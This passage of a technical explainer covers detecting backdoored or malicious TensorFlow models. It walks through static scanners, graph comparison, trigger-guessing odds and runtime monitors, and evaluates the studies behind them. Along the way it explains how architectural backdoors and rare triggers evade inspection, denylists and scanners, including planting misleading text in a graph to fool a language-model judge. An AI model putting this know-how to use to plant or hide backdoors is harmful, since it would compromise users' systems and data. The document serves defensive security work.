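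Some tools leave out the relevant nodes. Langford and colleagues point out that torchviz, a viewer for PyTorch models, draws only the parts with trainable parameters, so it doesn't show most architectural backdoors. When they added a backdoor to a two-layer network and printed the model's structure, the printout listed the declared layers but not the backdoor's arithmetic between them.

### Ordinary nodes with harmful settings

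Even an inspector who finds every node may not recognise the harmful ones. A trigger detector has to compare values, and the backdoor then has to choose between two answers. Honest models also do both:

| Operation | In an honest object detector | In a backdoored classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | checks a confidence score against a threshold | checks pixels against a stored pattern |
| Selection | keeps or drops a detected object | returns the model's answer or the attacker's |

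Both columns can contain the same operators. They differ in the constants and in the connections between nodes, neither of which is labeled with its purpose.

The constants may also look different from what the inspector expects. In the red-square backdoor by Wickens and colleagues, the detector checked for pure red, which most image files store as 255 for red and 0 for green and blue. But the classifier receives scaled pixel values, so the detector's thresholds were 2.15, −2.0 and −1.79, and someone who searched the graph for 255 would have missed them.

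The shape of the graph isn't conclusive either. Langford and colleagues show that part of a harmless copy of YOLOv5, an object detector, looks a lot like a backdoor. They suggest banning long chains of operations without trainable weights, but a ban would need a list of exceptions because such chains also occur in legitimate components like Mish, a function that some networks apply between layers.

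File operators raise the same problem, because the path decides whether a ReadFile node is harmful.

### Nodes that contain another program

A single node can contain a whole program in one of its settings. For example, TensorFlow's `XlaCallModule` operator runs a program stored in the node. The program is in StableHLO, a language that XLA, Google's compiler for machine-learning models, can compile. Such nodes often come from models written in JAX, Google's library for numerical computing, and exported to TensorFlow.

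The graph for y = 5x could then look like this:

| Name | Operator | Inputs | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | Placeholder | none | type: 32-bit decimal number; shape: a single value |
| y | XlaCallModule | x | module: a StableHLO program |

The list of operators is the same whether the program multiplies every input by five or multiplies one particular input by four.

The documentation of yobx, a library that converts these nodes to the ONNX format, says its converter handles constants, arithmetic, comparisons, matrix multiplication and calls to private functions inside them. These operations are enough for the gating formula, and the private functions add another level of nesting. yobx needs a separate parser to turn the program's text into a list of operations, and an inspector would need a similar tool.

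The inner program can also depend on code outside the model. JAX's *Exporting and serializing staged-out computations* warns that a StableHLO program may contain custom calls, which refer to C++ functions. As with custom operators, reading the model doesn't reveal what those functions do. JAX uses custom calls for a few operations, so their presence alone doesn't indicate an attack.

Other tools also embed programs in graph nodes. TensorFlow's documentation describes a `_TPUCompileMlir` node with an attached program for TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips. TensorFlow's integration with NVIDIA's TensorRT replaces parts of a graph with `TRTEngineOp` nodes, which can hold a compiled engine instead of the original operations. A compiled engine is harder to read than StableHLO, so it is better to ask the publisher for the unconverted model.

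TensorBoard, TensorFlow's own visualisation tool, can omit settings that are too large to display, so it may not show an embedded program. An inspector who hasn't decoded the program should record the node as unexamined, even if every other node is harmless.

### How often people find a backdoor

Two small studies tested whether people can spot an architectural backdoor by reading. Langford and colleagues recruited 11 people from a university computer science department, told them that a model might contain a backdoor, and gave them two minutes per model. The participants identified the backdoor in 37% of 30 reviews. They also suspected something in 40% of the reviews of clean models, often harmless code that set the initial weights or generated random numbers.

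Childress and colleagues describe the participants as professional reviewers, but five were undergraduates and five doctoral students. Langford and colleagues themselves call the results anecdotal.

In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026), Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues gave 14 practitioners four files each, a clean and a backdoored version of each of two models that process pictures and text. For the first 15 minutes, they only had to say which version they preferred. Nobody raised a security concern, and a majority preferred the backdoored version of each model, by 8 to 6 for one and 10 to 4 for the other.

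The researchers then warned the participants about a possible backdoor, described how it would behave and gave them five more minutes. One person found it in one of the models, and nobody found it in the other. The added code made up only 1 to 1.5% of each file, but the participants knew which files to read, whereas an auditor would first have to find the right file.

Both groups read Python code, so neither study measures how well people inspect a saved graph. A graph has no comments or descriptive structure, but it can make a separate path from input to output easier to see. The short time limits also make the results a poor guide to what a specialist could find in a week.

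Langford and colleagues also gave six backdoored models to two chatbots in January 2024. Bard found many of the backdoors but often flagged harmless code, while GPT-3.5 found none. Both chatbots are long out of date, and current language models may do much better.

### The odds of hitting a trigger

Testing avoids the need to understand the graph, but it reveals a hidden behaviour only if a test sets it off. Suppose a language model's trigger is two exact tokens at the start of the input. Tokens are the words and parts of words that the model processes, and this model knows 50,000 of them. If a tester picks tokens at random, the chance of hitting the trigger is:

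(1 / 50,000)² = 1 / 2,500,000,000 = 4 in 10 billion

The chance that at least one of a million random tests hits it is:

1 − (1 − 0.0000000004)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.0004, or 0.04%

The tester would need about 1.7 billion random tests for an even chance. Small changes to the trigger make a large difference:

| Trigger | Chance per random input | Chance in a million tests |
|---|---|---|
| One exact token at the start | 1 in 50,000 | almost certain |
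| Two exact tokens anywhere in a 1,000-token input | 4 in 10 million | 33% |
| Two exact tokens at the start | 4 in 10 billion | 0.04% |
| Three exact tokens at the start | 1 in 125 trillion | 1 in 125 million |

A tester who knew the form of the trigger could try every combination. At 1,000 predictions per second, testing all pairs of tokens would take 29 days, which is feasible for an important model. Testing all groups of three would take nearly 4,000 years.

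Even a tester who hits the trigger has to notice its effect. Random tokens make nonsense text, which has no correct answer to compare the model's output against. Unless the hidden response is conspicuous, the tester needs a trusted copy of the model to see that the answer has changed.

Researchers have already built triggers that ordinary text is very unlikely to contain. In *ImpNet* (2022), Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues altered a compiler to add a backdoor to the models it processed. Their text trigger is a particular pattern of distances between repeated words, such as "and". They estimate that there are about 4.8 million possible patterns, and they found no match for theirs in Wikipedia. Their image trigger depends on 300 yes-or-no conditions in a 10×10-pixel patch, which gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possibilities. These backdoors were in compiled models, not SavedModels, but the model format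 doesn't affect the odds of an ordinary input containing the trigger.

Broad triggers are much easier to hit. Briglia and colleagues used the words "image" and "car" in some of their attacks, and a tester who asks a model about pictures would soon type one of them. But another of their attacks used a Cyrillic letter that looks exactly like the Latin "o", and hardly anyone would type the Cyrillic one by accident in an English sentence. The red-square backdoor reacted to any pixel of nearly pure red, so an ordinary photo with a bright red object might set it off.

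A tester can also search for a trigger systematically. Childress and colleagues describe Neural Cleanse, which looks for the smallest change that makes a model give the same wrong answer for many inputs. It works well for simple triggers but has difficulty with triggers that combine several conditions. Methods of this kind often improve a guess step by step, which they can't do if the backdoor responds only to an exact match, because an almost correct trigger then has no more effect than a completely wrong one. DeBackdoor, a newer method, tries many trigger shapes and patterns using only the model's answers. Childress and colleagues report near-perfect detection in its tests, but an attacker can choose a trigger outside the range it searches.

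### Accuracy scores and file hashes

Accuracy benchmarks use ordinary inputs, which rarely contain the trigger, so a backdoor built with the gating formula usually doesn't lower the score. Clifford and colleagues measured no loss of accuracy in their backdoored models. A larger benchmark of the same kind wouldn't help, and a score that exactly matches the published one doesn't rule out a backdoor.

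Even a trigger that does occur in the benchmark may barely affect the overall score. The backdoor that changed "German shepherd" to "Pomeranian" was in a classifier with 1,000 classes. On a test set with equal numbers of pictures per class, it could lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, although the score for German shepherds would fall to zero. Testers should therefore check the results for each class, not just the average.

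Benchmarks also miss most attacks on the host, since these attacks can leave the predictions correct. A benchmark that calls only `serving_default` doesn't test the model's other entry points.

As with an operator library, a matching hash shows that a model file hasn't changed since the publisher hashed it, but the file may already have contained a backdoor. The hash also doesn't cover the software that runs the model, so a malicious add-on like the one in *(A)iSpy* would leave the hash unchanged. A mismatch doesn't prove an attack either, because two harmless exports of the same model can differ in details such as the numbers in function names.

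Clifford and colleagues add that someone who relies on a digital signature still has to trust the signer's whole supply chain, including the compiler.

### What inspection catches

TensorFlow's developers are right that no general method reliably detects malicious models, but inspection can find many of the simpler attacks. In a small model, a few extra nodes are obvious, and a fixed path to a private key stands out in a model of any size.

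Langford and colleagues consider the compiled graph one of the clearest places to find a backdoor that has its own path or repeatedly leaves and rejoins the normal layers. They advise checking the graph after all optimisation. Clifford and colleagues show that the search is much harder in machine code. In one compiled language model, the backdoor added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function, and the overall structure of the program looked the same. They concluded that finding it was possible mainly for someone who already knew how the attack worked.

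Inspection is much more effective when the inspector has a trusted graph to compare against. Childress and colleagues recommend that developers keep an exact specification of the intended architecture and use a program to list every way the exported model differs from it. The inspector then has to explain a few dozen differences instead of thousands of nodes. This works for a well-known architecture that the inspector can rebuild from trusted code, but a new architecture may have no reference.

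An inspector who has no reference to compare against can trace the data through the graph. Langford and colleagues argue that a backdoor's trigger detector has to read something whose meaning the attacker knows, such as the original input or the final output, so a defender only needs to check the few places that handle such data. This assumes that the attacker doesn't know the weights, as when the victim trains the model. Someone who publishes a finished SavedModel does know them and can also build a detector that reads values from the middle of the network. Checking only those few places is therefore safest when the user will retrain the model from scratch.

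Inspection can also make testing more effective. A trigger that would take thousands of years to guess may be stored as a few constants in the graph. An inspector who finds a suspicious comparison can work out which input would satisfy it and run the model on that input in an isolated environment. If the output changes as expected, that one test confirms the backdoor.

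## Scanners that read the file without running it

A static scanner searches a model file for signs of an attack without running the model. It can usually check a file in seconds, so a company can scan every model its staff download. The result depends on which parts of the file the scanner reads and what it compares them with.

### The steps of a scan

The scanner first identifies the file's format. A file name ending in `.pb` suggests a TensorFlow graph, but an attacker can choose any name, so the scanner should also check the contents. A model folder may contain a pickle file, a Python script or a compiled library alongside the graph, and each needs its own check.

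The scanner parses `saved_model.pb` as plain data. It has to read every meta graph and every function in the library, including functions that no signature calls, because those may still run during loading. An attacker can use a malformed file to exploit the scanner's parser, so the scanner should run in an isolated process with memory and time limits.

Next, the scanner lists the operators and works out which entry points lead to each one. In the photo classifier that reads a picture from a path supplied by the caller, the prediction function leads to ReadFile and DecodeJpeg, and the saving function leads to an operator that writes checkpoints. The scanner also has to decode any program embedded in a node.

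The scanner compares the operators with a list. Simple scanners stop there, but more thorough ones also inspect the operators' settings and follow the data in both directions. For ReadFile, they trace the file path back to the node that supplies it and the file's contents forward to the nodes that use them. In the photo classifier, the contents go only to the picture decoder. A connection to a network operator would be alarming.

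Finally, the scanner reports each finding and its severity. Protect AI's *ModelScan*, for example, has four levels, from low to critical. These levels reflect how dangerous the developers consider an operator and don't measure how likely the model is to be malicious.

### What current tools check

TensorFlow includes a command-line tool called `saved_model_cli`, whose scan command searches a SavedModel for operators on a denylist. An operator that isn't on the list causes no warning, even if TensorFlow has no definition for it. The tool can also run the model, so users need to choose the command carefully.

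ModelScan is free and reads SavedModel files, Keras files, and pickle and related formats. Its list of supported formats doesn't include LiteRT. The documentation for version 0.8.8 shows a model that uses ReadFile and WriteFile nodes to copy the user's Amazon cloud credentials to another location, and advises users to reject the model. Protect AI says the scanner looks for unsafe code signatures, but doesn't explain how it handles unknown operators. Users who want custom operators reported can check whether ModelScan does this by scanning a harmless model that contains one.

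Users have to install ModelScan's optional TensorFlow scanner separately. They should also turn on the option that lists skipped files, since a report may have no warnings only because the tool skipped the graph.

ModelAudit, from the security company Promptfoo, covers many more formats, including LiteRT. Promptfoo's *ModelAudit Scanners* lists SavedModel checks for operators that access files or the system, for calls to Python functions, and for operations that could run commands. It lists checks for custom operators in LiteRT and ONNX files but not in SavedModel files, so ModelAudit may not report every unknown operator in a SavedModel.

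ModelAudit also looks for unusual weights, which may come from a backdoor trained into the model. It flags output neurons whose weights are much larger than those of their neighbours or follow a very different pattern. This check can't find an architectural backdoor that has no weights.

According to its package page, *ModelAudit* 0.2.45 has 44 scanners, which report when they could read only part of a file. This makes a clean result easier to interpret, though such a result still covers only the threats the scanners look for. The page also warns that the `--trust-loaders` option may rebuild objects from the model file to read its descriptive data. Users should turn it on only for models they trust, and on an isolated machine.

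Companies often run these tools automatically and read the result from an exit code, a number a program returns when it finishes. Both tools return 0 if they find nothing, 1 if they find a problem and 2 if the scan fails. ModelScan also returns 3 if it receives no supported files and 4 if the command is wrong. A script that blocks models only when the code is 1 would let through a malformed file that crashes the scanner, so it is safer to accept a model only when the code is 0.

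### What the results on Hugging Face mean

*Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) reports that Hugging Face's own scanning consists of an antivirus program and a check of the Python modules that pickle files import. A clean result from these scans is therefore almost no evidence that a SavedModel's graph is safe.

Guardian, the commercial scanner that Protect AI developed and Palo Alto Networks now offers, examines TensorFlow graphs. It reports the unknown operators that Palo Alto Networks warns about, as well as two groups of standard operators. One class, from Protect AI, covers operators that the company considers unsafe, such as WriteFile. A separate class, from Palo Alto Networks, covers operators that read files and could leak data when combined with other techniques.

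Guardian accepts a standard operator unless a rule lists it, but reports any unknown operator, even if nobody has found anything wrong with it. A clean result means the model contains no unknown operators and none of the standard ones in Guardian's warning classes.

The public results give users little help in judging a warning. Palo Alto Networks' *keras-io / TF_Decision_Trees*, from June 2025, marks a model as "suspicious" because it contains unknown operators. The model's name suggests the operators come from TensorFlow Decision Forests, a Google library that adds custom operators for decision trees. If so, the warning correctly identifies a dependency but isn't evidence of an attack. The same page rates the model "unsafe" for containing a custom Keras layer.

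Protect AI's *alexanderkroner / MSI-Net*, from November 2024, rates another model "unsafe" because of a standard operator. It doesn't name the operator, the function that contains it or the path it uses, so readers have to inspect the graph themselves to find out whether the model reads its own word list or a private key.

### MalHug's search of Hugging Face

The largest early search for malicious models on Hugging Face found no confirmed attack through TensorFlow operators, but it barely checked for them. Zhao and colleagues built a scanner called MalHug and ran it for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. By July 2024 it had analysed 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets, totalling 179.4 terabytes.

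MalHug extracts suspicious Python code from a file and traces how data moves through it. For example, if the code reads system information and then sends it over the network, MalHug treats this as possible data theft. This is more informative than checking the code against a list of forbidden functions, because either action alone may be harmless.

The researchers identified 91 malicious models, or about one in 7,800. Seventy-six used pickle or a related format, and 15 used Keras Lambda layers. The attacks included stealing information and giving an attacker remote control of the computer. Some of the 91 were demonstrations by security researchers.

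TensorFlow files made up only about 2.5% of the model files, and MalHug found 35 cases of operators such as ReadFile and WriteFile. Zhao and colleagues say in one place that these cases would undergo further inspection, but elsewhere that they did no more than flag them, because such operators can't directly run system commands. That reason is weak, since a model can write a file that another program later runs. The study doesn't show whether any of the 35 cases were malicious.

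MalHug also searched the descriptions of a model's layers for a short list of TensorFlow functions. The published algorithm names only two, one for reading files and one for writing them. The search took place before Zhu and colleagues showed how many other operators attackers could misuse. MalHug's developers had no reliable collection of known malicious models to test it on, so they couldn't measure how many attacks it missed.

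The study is more than two years old and is weak evidence of how common malicious SavedModels are today. It is mainly useful for showing that people do upload malicious models, and that the cases confirmed in 2024 used Python code rather than TensorFlow graphs. Attackers had little reason to use a graph while pickle files offered an easier way to run code.

### Denylists and allowlists

A denylist is easy to use and lets most models through, but it blocks only operators that someone already knows are dangerous. As TensorFlow gains new operators, the denylist permits each one until someone adds it to the list.

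A longer list also produces more false alarms, as MalHug's results with Python code show. Its list of risky functions produced 4,639 matches in models and dataset scripts. Of these, 4,231 were calls to `getattr`, which fetches part of an object by name, and the researchers found no malicious use among them. Removing `getattr` from the list would avoid 91% of the matches, but attackers can use it to reach dangerous functions.

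An allowlist permits only the operators it lists, so a new or custom operator fails the check until someone approves it. This may be little work for a company that runs a few types of image classifier, because it can collect the operators from versions it built itself and add others when a new model needs them. A public site with thousands of different models would have to review far more exceptions.

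Hugging Face's *check_tf_ops.py* implements a simple allowlist. It reads a SavedModel as data, collects the operators from every meta graph and compares them with a permitted list. The script checks whether a model can be converted to ONNX, so its list isn't a security recommendation. It ignores the operators that save and restore checkpoints because SavedModels normally contain them.

An allowlist can also be too permissive if it includes operators with hidden abilities. A list limited to arithmetic would block those operators, but it would still accept a backdoor built only from arithmetic operators.

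### One checkpoint operator in two models

Suppose a user has two copies of MobileNet. The first is harmless and contains `SaveV2`, an operator that writes checkpoints, in the function TensorFlow uses to save the model. In the second, an attacker has added another `SaveV2` node to the prediction function. Each prediction overwrites the stored values of a different model on the same machine, and the other model starts giving wrong answers.

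The two nodes look like this:

| | Harmless node | Added node |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | SaveV2 | SaveV2 |
| When it runs | when a program saves the model | at every prediction |
| Source of the path | the program that saves the model | a constant in the graph |
| Values it writes | the model's own variables | values chosen by the attacker |

A scanner that looks only at operator names gives both copies the same verdict:

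| Method | Harmless copy | Altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| Denylist without SaveV2 | accepts | accepts |
| Denylist with SaveV2 | rejects | rejects |
| One allowlist for the whole file, with SaveV2 | accepts | accepts |
| Separate allowlists for prediction and saving | accepts | rejects, because predictions don't need to save checkpoints |
| Inspection of the path | accepts | rejects, because the path is fixed and leads outside the model's folder |
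| Comparison with a trusted graph | finds no difference | finds the extra node and its constants |

Putting `SaveV2` on the denylist would reject a large share of ordinary SavedModels, but leaving it off would miss the attack. Separate allowlists avoid this problem if the scanner follows the calls between functions and doesn't rely on their names, since an attacker could give a prediction function a name that suggests it saves the model.

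Inspecting the path also works here because the path is a constant. An unresolved path in a node that writes files during predictions is reason enough to stop and ask the publisher.

### Comparing with a trusted graph

Comparison with a trusted graph is the only method in the table that can also find attacks made purely of arithmetic. The defender builds the same architecture from trusted source code, exports it and compares the resulting graph with the one being checked.

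Take the graph for y = 5x and an altered version that returns 4x for one particular input. The altered graph has five more nodes:

| Operator | Trusted graph | Altered graph |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | 1 | 1 |
| Const | 1 | 3 |
| Mul | 1 | 2 |
| Equal | 0 | 1 |
| SelectV2 | 0 | 1 |

A denylist of file and network operators flags neither graph, and an allowlist of ordinary arithmetic and selection operators accepts both. The comparison reveals the extra nodes, and the constants show which input triggers the wrong answer.

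The comparison has to include the nodes' settings and the connections between them, as well as the number of each operator. If the attacker changed the constant from 5 to 4, the counts would stay the same but the model would return 4x for every input.

A program that compares two graphs should ignore the names of nodes and functions and identify each node by its operator, settings and inputs. The node y, for example, is a multiplication whose inputs are a Placeholder and a constant with the value 5. If both graphs contain a node with this description, the program can match the two nodes even if their names differ.

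Exporting with a different version of TensorFlow or different input sizes may produce different nodes. The defender should use the publisher's version and settings if possible, then examine the remaining differences. If the publisher also used a converter, the defender needs a trusted copy of it to make the reference graph.

A match shows that the graph does what the trusted one does, as long as both machines use the same kernels. It doesn't rule out a backdoor in the weights.

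A defender who plans to load the downloaded weights into the trusted graph can still use the comparison to check whether someone tampered with the published model. A company can also use it to check that its own export process hasn't added anything. For a similar reason, Protect AI recommends scanning before using a downloaded model, after training and before deployment.

### A language model as the judge

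A scanner that checks one operator at a time may miss an attack that combines several innocent-looking ones. Nabeel and Starov propose using a large language model to look for such combinations in the graph.

Their proposal builds on a search of the TensorFlow 2.18.0 source code. They gave a language model four tools: one to find functions that TensorFlow can save in a model, one to look for hidden abilities, one to search the official documentation and one to search the web. The language model used these tools repeatedly to find functions that could read or write files, or send or receive data over a network. The paper lists seven manually checked examples but doesn't say how many functions the search found.

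To scan a model, Nabeel and Starov start with an ordinary scanner and treat any warning as a sign that the model is compromised. By that rule, users would have to reject the decision-tree model from Keras, even though its unknown operators may be harmless. If the ordinary scanner finds nothing, the language model receives the graph and works through a prompt in three steps:

1. Decide whether each operator could access files or the network.
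2. Look for suspicious sequences. One example is an operator that lists files, followed by one that reads a file and one that sends data to another computer.
3. Judge whether the model is malicious and explain why.

The explanation would be more useful than a one-word verdict because a person could check the sequence against the graph. Looking at sequences could also reduce false alarms, since a ReadFile node whose output goes only to an image decoder is much less worrying than one connected to a node that sends data over a network.

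Nabeel and Starov report no test of this method on a collection of harmless and harmful models, so readers can't tell how many attacks it would miss or how many harmless models it would reject. Their claim that it offers a way forward is reasonable as a proposal, but a company should test the method before relying on it.

The prompt also covers only file and network access. An arithmetic backdoor doesn't need either, so the language model would have no instruction to look for one. Large graphs may not fit into a single prompt, and splitting them could separate the steps of an attack. The attacker controls the names and text constants in the graph and could use them to mislead the language model, for example by including a statement that the TensorFlow model has passed a security review.

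The method also shares a problem with JFrog's script, because Nabeel and Starov suggest loading the model to extract its graph.

Nabeel and Starov's two example attacks probably wouldn't work on another machine as printed. One reads a secret file and sends it to the attacker, and the other downloads a malicious program and writes it to disk. Both pass the data through a Python callback, but TensorFlow doesn't save the callback's function in the graph, so on a victim's machine the callback should fail before the first example sends the file or the second writes the program. Nabeel and Starov say that a victim who downloads the first model "gets compromised", but they don't describe a test on a second machine.

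The callbacks also make the examples easier to detect than the paper suggests. ModelAudit should flag both examples, because its documentation lists calls to Python functions among the things it checks for in a SavedModel. The attacks by Zhu and colleagues still support the broader warning about hidden abilities.

Nabeel and Starov recommend sandboxing any model from an unverified source, even if it passes both the ordinary scanner and the language model, because some harmful behaviour may appear only at runtime.

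## Running the model and recording what it does

Runtime monitoring means running the model on an isolated machine and recording what it does. A static scanner, by contrast, has to recognise an attack from how it appears in the file.

This works because a program needs a system call to open a file, contact another computer or start a second program, and a monitor can record each call. For example, when the copy of MobileNet with the added `SaveV2` node makes a prediction, the process makes a system call to write to a file outside the model's folder. It would need a similar call if the attacker had used `WriteFile` or a custom operator instead.

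### Telling an attack from ordinary activity

It is hard to decide which requests belong to an attack. In *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) traced 12,973 models from Hugging Face while they loaded. They flagged any file that opened a network socket, started a program or changed a file's permissions, among other things, and then checked the results by hand. Only 14 of the 86 flagged files were malicious. The other 72 had opened a socket, attached it to the machine's own internal address and closed it again without contacting another computer.

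Digregorio and colleagues later traced a similar false alarm to a networking library that another package had imported while the model loaded, so the model itself didn't cause it. The 72 earlier false alarms may have the same cause.

TensorFlow also makes many system calls of its own. It reads its libraries from disk, checks what kind of processor the machine has and starts threads to do several calculations at once. A useful monitor has to separate these calls from the ones that could reveal a backdoor.

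### One monitored run

ModelShield, the monitor that Ali and Case built, handles 36 file formats, including SavedModel. When a user gives it a SavedModel that classifies pictures, ModelShield first identifies the format and picks a ready-made software environment, which in this case contains TensorFlow 2.17.

ModelShield then needs an input for the model. For an image classifier, it generates an image of random pixels. It takes the expected image size from the model's metadata if possible, and otherwise uses a default or guesses from the folder's name.

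Before loading the model, ModelShield wraps TensorFlow's load function. The wrapper records an identification number and the current phase (loading or execution), then calls the original function. It stores both values in a table in the operating system's kernel, next to the calling thread's number. ModelShield wraps the model's prediction functions in the same way.

ModelShield runs the model in a separate process with limits on its memory and processor time. It records the process's system calls using eBPF, a Linux feature for running small programs safely inside the kernel. For each call, the eBPF program looks up the thread in the table and labels the call with the matching phase.

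TensorFlow may run an operation on a different thread from the one that requested it, which complicates the bookkeeping. When a thread starts another thread or process, ModelShield copies the table entry to the new one. It also records which process started which, so it can label calls that arrive before the copy is ready. If both methods fail, it assigns the call to the model it is currently testing.

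These labels exclude whatever TensorFlow did before the model loaded. But they don't show whether a call came from the model's graph or TensorFlow's own code, since both run inside the same function call. To tell the two apart, ModelShield compares the recorded calls with 195 patterns of malicious behaviour.

Any attack triggered during the run will execute, so Ali and Case used virtual machines without sensitive data. Some attacks also contact the attacker, who may then notice that someone is testing the model.

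### MOAT's lists of expected actions

Digregorio and colleagues take the opposite approach with MOAT, which lists what harmless models do and treats everything else as suspicious. A single list can cover many TensorFlow models because they need much the same things from the operating system, even if one classifies pictures and another translates text. Such a list would be hard to write for software in general, because programs like text editors and web browsers have very different needs.

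RE-MOAT, the researchers' implementation, has a separate list for each combination of framework and phase. The published summary for TensorFlow predictions comes down to this:

| Action | Expected during a TensorFlow prediction |
|---|---|
| Reading files | the Python installation, the model's own folder and a few named system files |
| Starting programs | `uname`, which reports the type of system |
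| Printing | normal output and error messages |
| Asking about the system | yes |
| Writing other files | no |
| Opening network connections | no |

To build the lists, the researchers ran 600 harmless models they had generated, including 100 SavedModels, and about 1,000 more from Hugging Face. They reviewed each new kind of action by hand to check whether an attacker could abuse it. They finished the lists before testing any malicious models. Together, the lists contain only 27 different entries, and the researchers estimate that an experienced analyst could add a new framework in one or two working days.

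RE-MOAT imports the libraries and prepares the hardware first, then starts recording immediately before it calls the model and stops immediately afterwards. This keeps most of the framework's own activity out of the record and would prevent false alarms like the one from the networking library.

For TensorFlow, RE-MOAT has a list for predictions but none for loading a SavedModel. An attack in an initialisation function runs during loading, so it may finish before the recording starts. ModelShield records both loading and prediction.

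### How RE-MOAT performed

RE-MOAT detected all 31 proofs of concept in its first test. Four were the TensorAbuse attacks, in which Zhu and colleagues misused TensorFlow's built-in operators. Another 23 exploited eight published vulnerabilities, seven in Keras and one in PyTorch.

The last four used a Keras layer that loads a SavedModel even when Keras's safe mode is on. Digregorio and colleagues found this weakness while studying harmless models, because RE-MOAT's reports showed which files the layer opened. Keras's developers confirmed it and said they already knew about it. Tenable's advisory about safe mode seems to describe the same weakness.

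Most of the 31 samples pursue one of the four TensorAbuse goals, each through a different vulnerability, so they are less varied than one might expect from their number. They are still a good test of the principle because RE-MOAT has no rules for particular vulnerabilities. The researchers did not test attacks that try to detect the monitor and hide from it.

To measure false alarms, the researchers loaded 77,974 model files from Hugging Face. RE-MOAT flagged 23, and a manual check confirmed that all 23 were malicious. The test covered only the loading phase of PyTorch and Keras files, so it is weak evidence about SavedModels. Nobody examined the files that RE-MOAT passed, so the number of missed attacks is unknown. The researchers left out 10,815 files that needed software the test machine didn't have.

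The third test compared several tools on 334 models from a collection that other researchers had assembled. Digregorio and colleagues disagreed with some of its labels. They moved 21 models from "malicious" to "benign" because the models could not harm the host, and they published the results under both sets of labels:

| Tool | False alarms, new labels | Missed, new labels | False alarms, original labels | Missed, original labels |
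|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-MOAT | 0 of 275 | 0 of 59 | 0 of 254 | 21 of 80 |
| ModelScan | 35 of 275 | 5 of 59 | 16 of 254 | 7 of 80 |
| Tracer by Casey and colleagues | 1 of 275 | 17 of 59 | 1 of 254 | 38 of 80 |

RE-MOAT therefore misses either none of the malicious models or 26.2% of them, depending on the labels. The new labels are reasonable, because 18 of the 21 models only print a message. But they also turn all of RE-MOAT's misses into correct answers, so its perfect score depends on the researchers' own definition of an attack. The collection contains only pickle-based models, not SavedModels.

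### How ModelShield performed

Ali and Case tested ModelShield on 252 benign and 84 malicious files from the same collection. It raised no false alarms but missed 37 of the malicious files, or 44%:

| Reason for the miss | Files |
|---|---|
| The file only printed a message | 16 |
| It wrote a file in a harmless place | 4 |
| It did something else without a harmful effect | 3 |
| It needed packages that were missing | 5 |
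| It attacked Windows, but the test ran on Linux | 4 |
| It contained broken code or referred to a missing file | 4 |
| The collection had wrongly labelled it as malicious | 1 |

When Ali and Case installed the missing packages, ModelShield detected those five files too, which reduced the misses to 32. They point out that ModelShield reported every malicious pattern it recorded. That is a fair point about files that only print a message, but it is less reassuring for the nine files that needed other packages or Windows, because they could have harmed a user who had that software.

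ModelShield also detected all four TensorAbuse attacks, and its records show what each one did:

| Attack | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| File leak | read a private login key, then connected to the attacker's server and sent data |
| IP exposure | connected to the attacker's server and sent data |
| Code execution | wrote a script to the folder for temporary files |
| Shell access | wrote to a file in the login-key folder and connected to the attacker's server |

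All four attacks acted during predictions, and RE-MOAT's results agree. A monitor that only loads the model would have missed them.

Some of ModelShield's explanations are less reliable than its verdicts. It reports the file leak and the IP exposure as theft of hardware information too, because the process read a system file about the processor before it connected to the server. RE-MOAT lists this file among those that TensorFlow normally reads during predictions, so TensorFlow itself may have read it. The connection is much better evidence of an attack.

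### The warnings that Ali and Case did not count

Two static scanners also raised warnings about the TensorAbuse samples. ModelScan flagged the file leak and the shell access because their graphs contain operators that call functions on another computer. ModelAudit flagged all four attacks because they contain checkpoint operators. Ali and Case counted none of these warnings as detections, because both scanners give the same warnings about harmless models that contain those operators.

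Most SavedModels contain checkpoint operators, which is a good reason to discount ModelAudit's warnings. ModelScan's warnings are more useful because few finished models need to call functions on another computer.

Ali and Case were also stricter here than in their test on pickle files, where they counted each correct warning as a detection and listed false alarms separately. By that method, ModelScan would have detected two of the four attacks and ModelAudit all four, with an unknown number of false alarms. Zhu and colleagues had found that ModelScan detected none of the four attacks, so its developers may have extended its list since.

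### Expected actions compared with attack patterns

The two monitors have the same strengths and weaknesses as allowlists and denylists in static scanning, but they apply their lists to behaviour:

| | RE-MOAT | ModelShield |
|---|---|---|
| What it reports | any action outside the expected list | sequences that match a known attack pattern |
| Unfamiliar harmless action | false alarm | no alarm |
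| Unfamiliar attack | detected if it does anything unexpected | missed until someone adds a pattern |
| TensorFlow phases | predictions | loading and predictions |
| Recording method | a debugger pauses the process at each system call | a program in the kernel records the calls |

Each ModelShield pattern is a series of steps in a fixed order. One pattern for stolen passwords and keys, for example, requires the process to open a sensitive file, read it, connect to an outside address and send data. ModelShield also checks that the steps are related. The amount of data sent has to be plausible for the amount read, allowing for encodings that make the data longer. This prevents a false alarm when a model reads a settings file and separately downloads its weights.

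Patterns cover only behaviour that someone has thought of. Ali and Case had a language model, GPT-5.5, review the records of 10,000 models that ModelShield had classified as harmless. GPT-5.5 found one that ran an unexpected system command. They confirmed the finding and added a pattern for it, bringing the total to 195. GPT-5.5 also confidently reported an attack in a harmless model, so a person still had to check its findings.

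HiddenLayer's image classifier would be a harder case because it reveals a file's contents through its predictions and doesn't need a network connection. A pattern that ends with sending data wouldn't match it. Ali and Case write that ModelShield ignores reads of sensitive files unless a harmful step follows, but their list of patterns includes reading a password or key file during a prediction. ModelShield might therefore report a stolen login key but would probably miss a stolen business document. RE-MOAT should flag either file if the model reads it during the test and the file is outside the expected folders.

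RE-MOAT would also flag a harmless photo classifier that uses ReadFile to open a picture in the user's own folder. The tester could avoid this by putting the picture in the model's folder. A TensorFlow update could also cause false alarms if the new version reads a system file that isn't on the list, though Digregorio and colleagues tested several versions of the frameworks and didn't have to change the lists.

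As with static scanning, an organisation that runs a few familiar kinds of model should prefer a list of expected actions, while patterns are more practical for a large public site.

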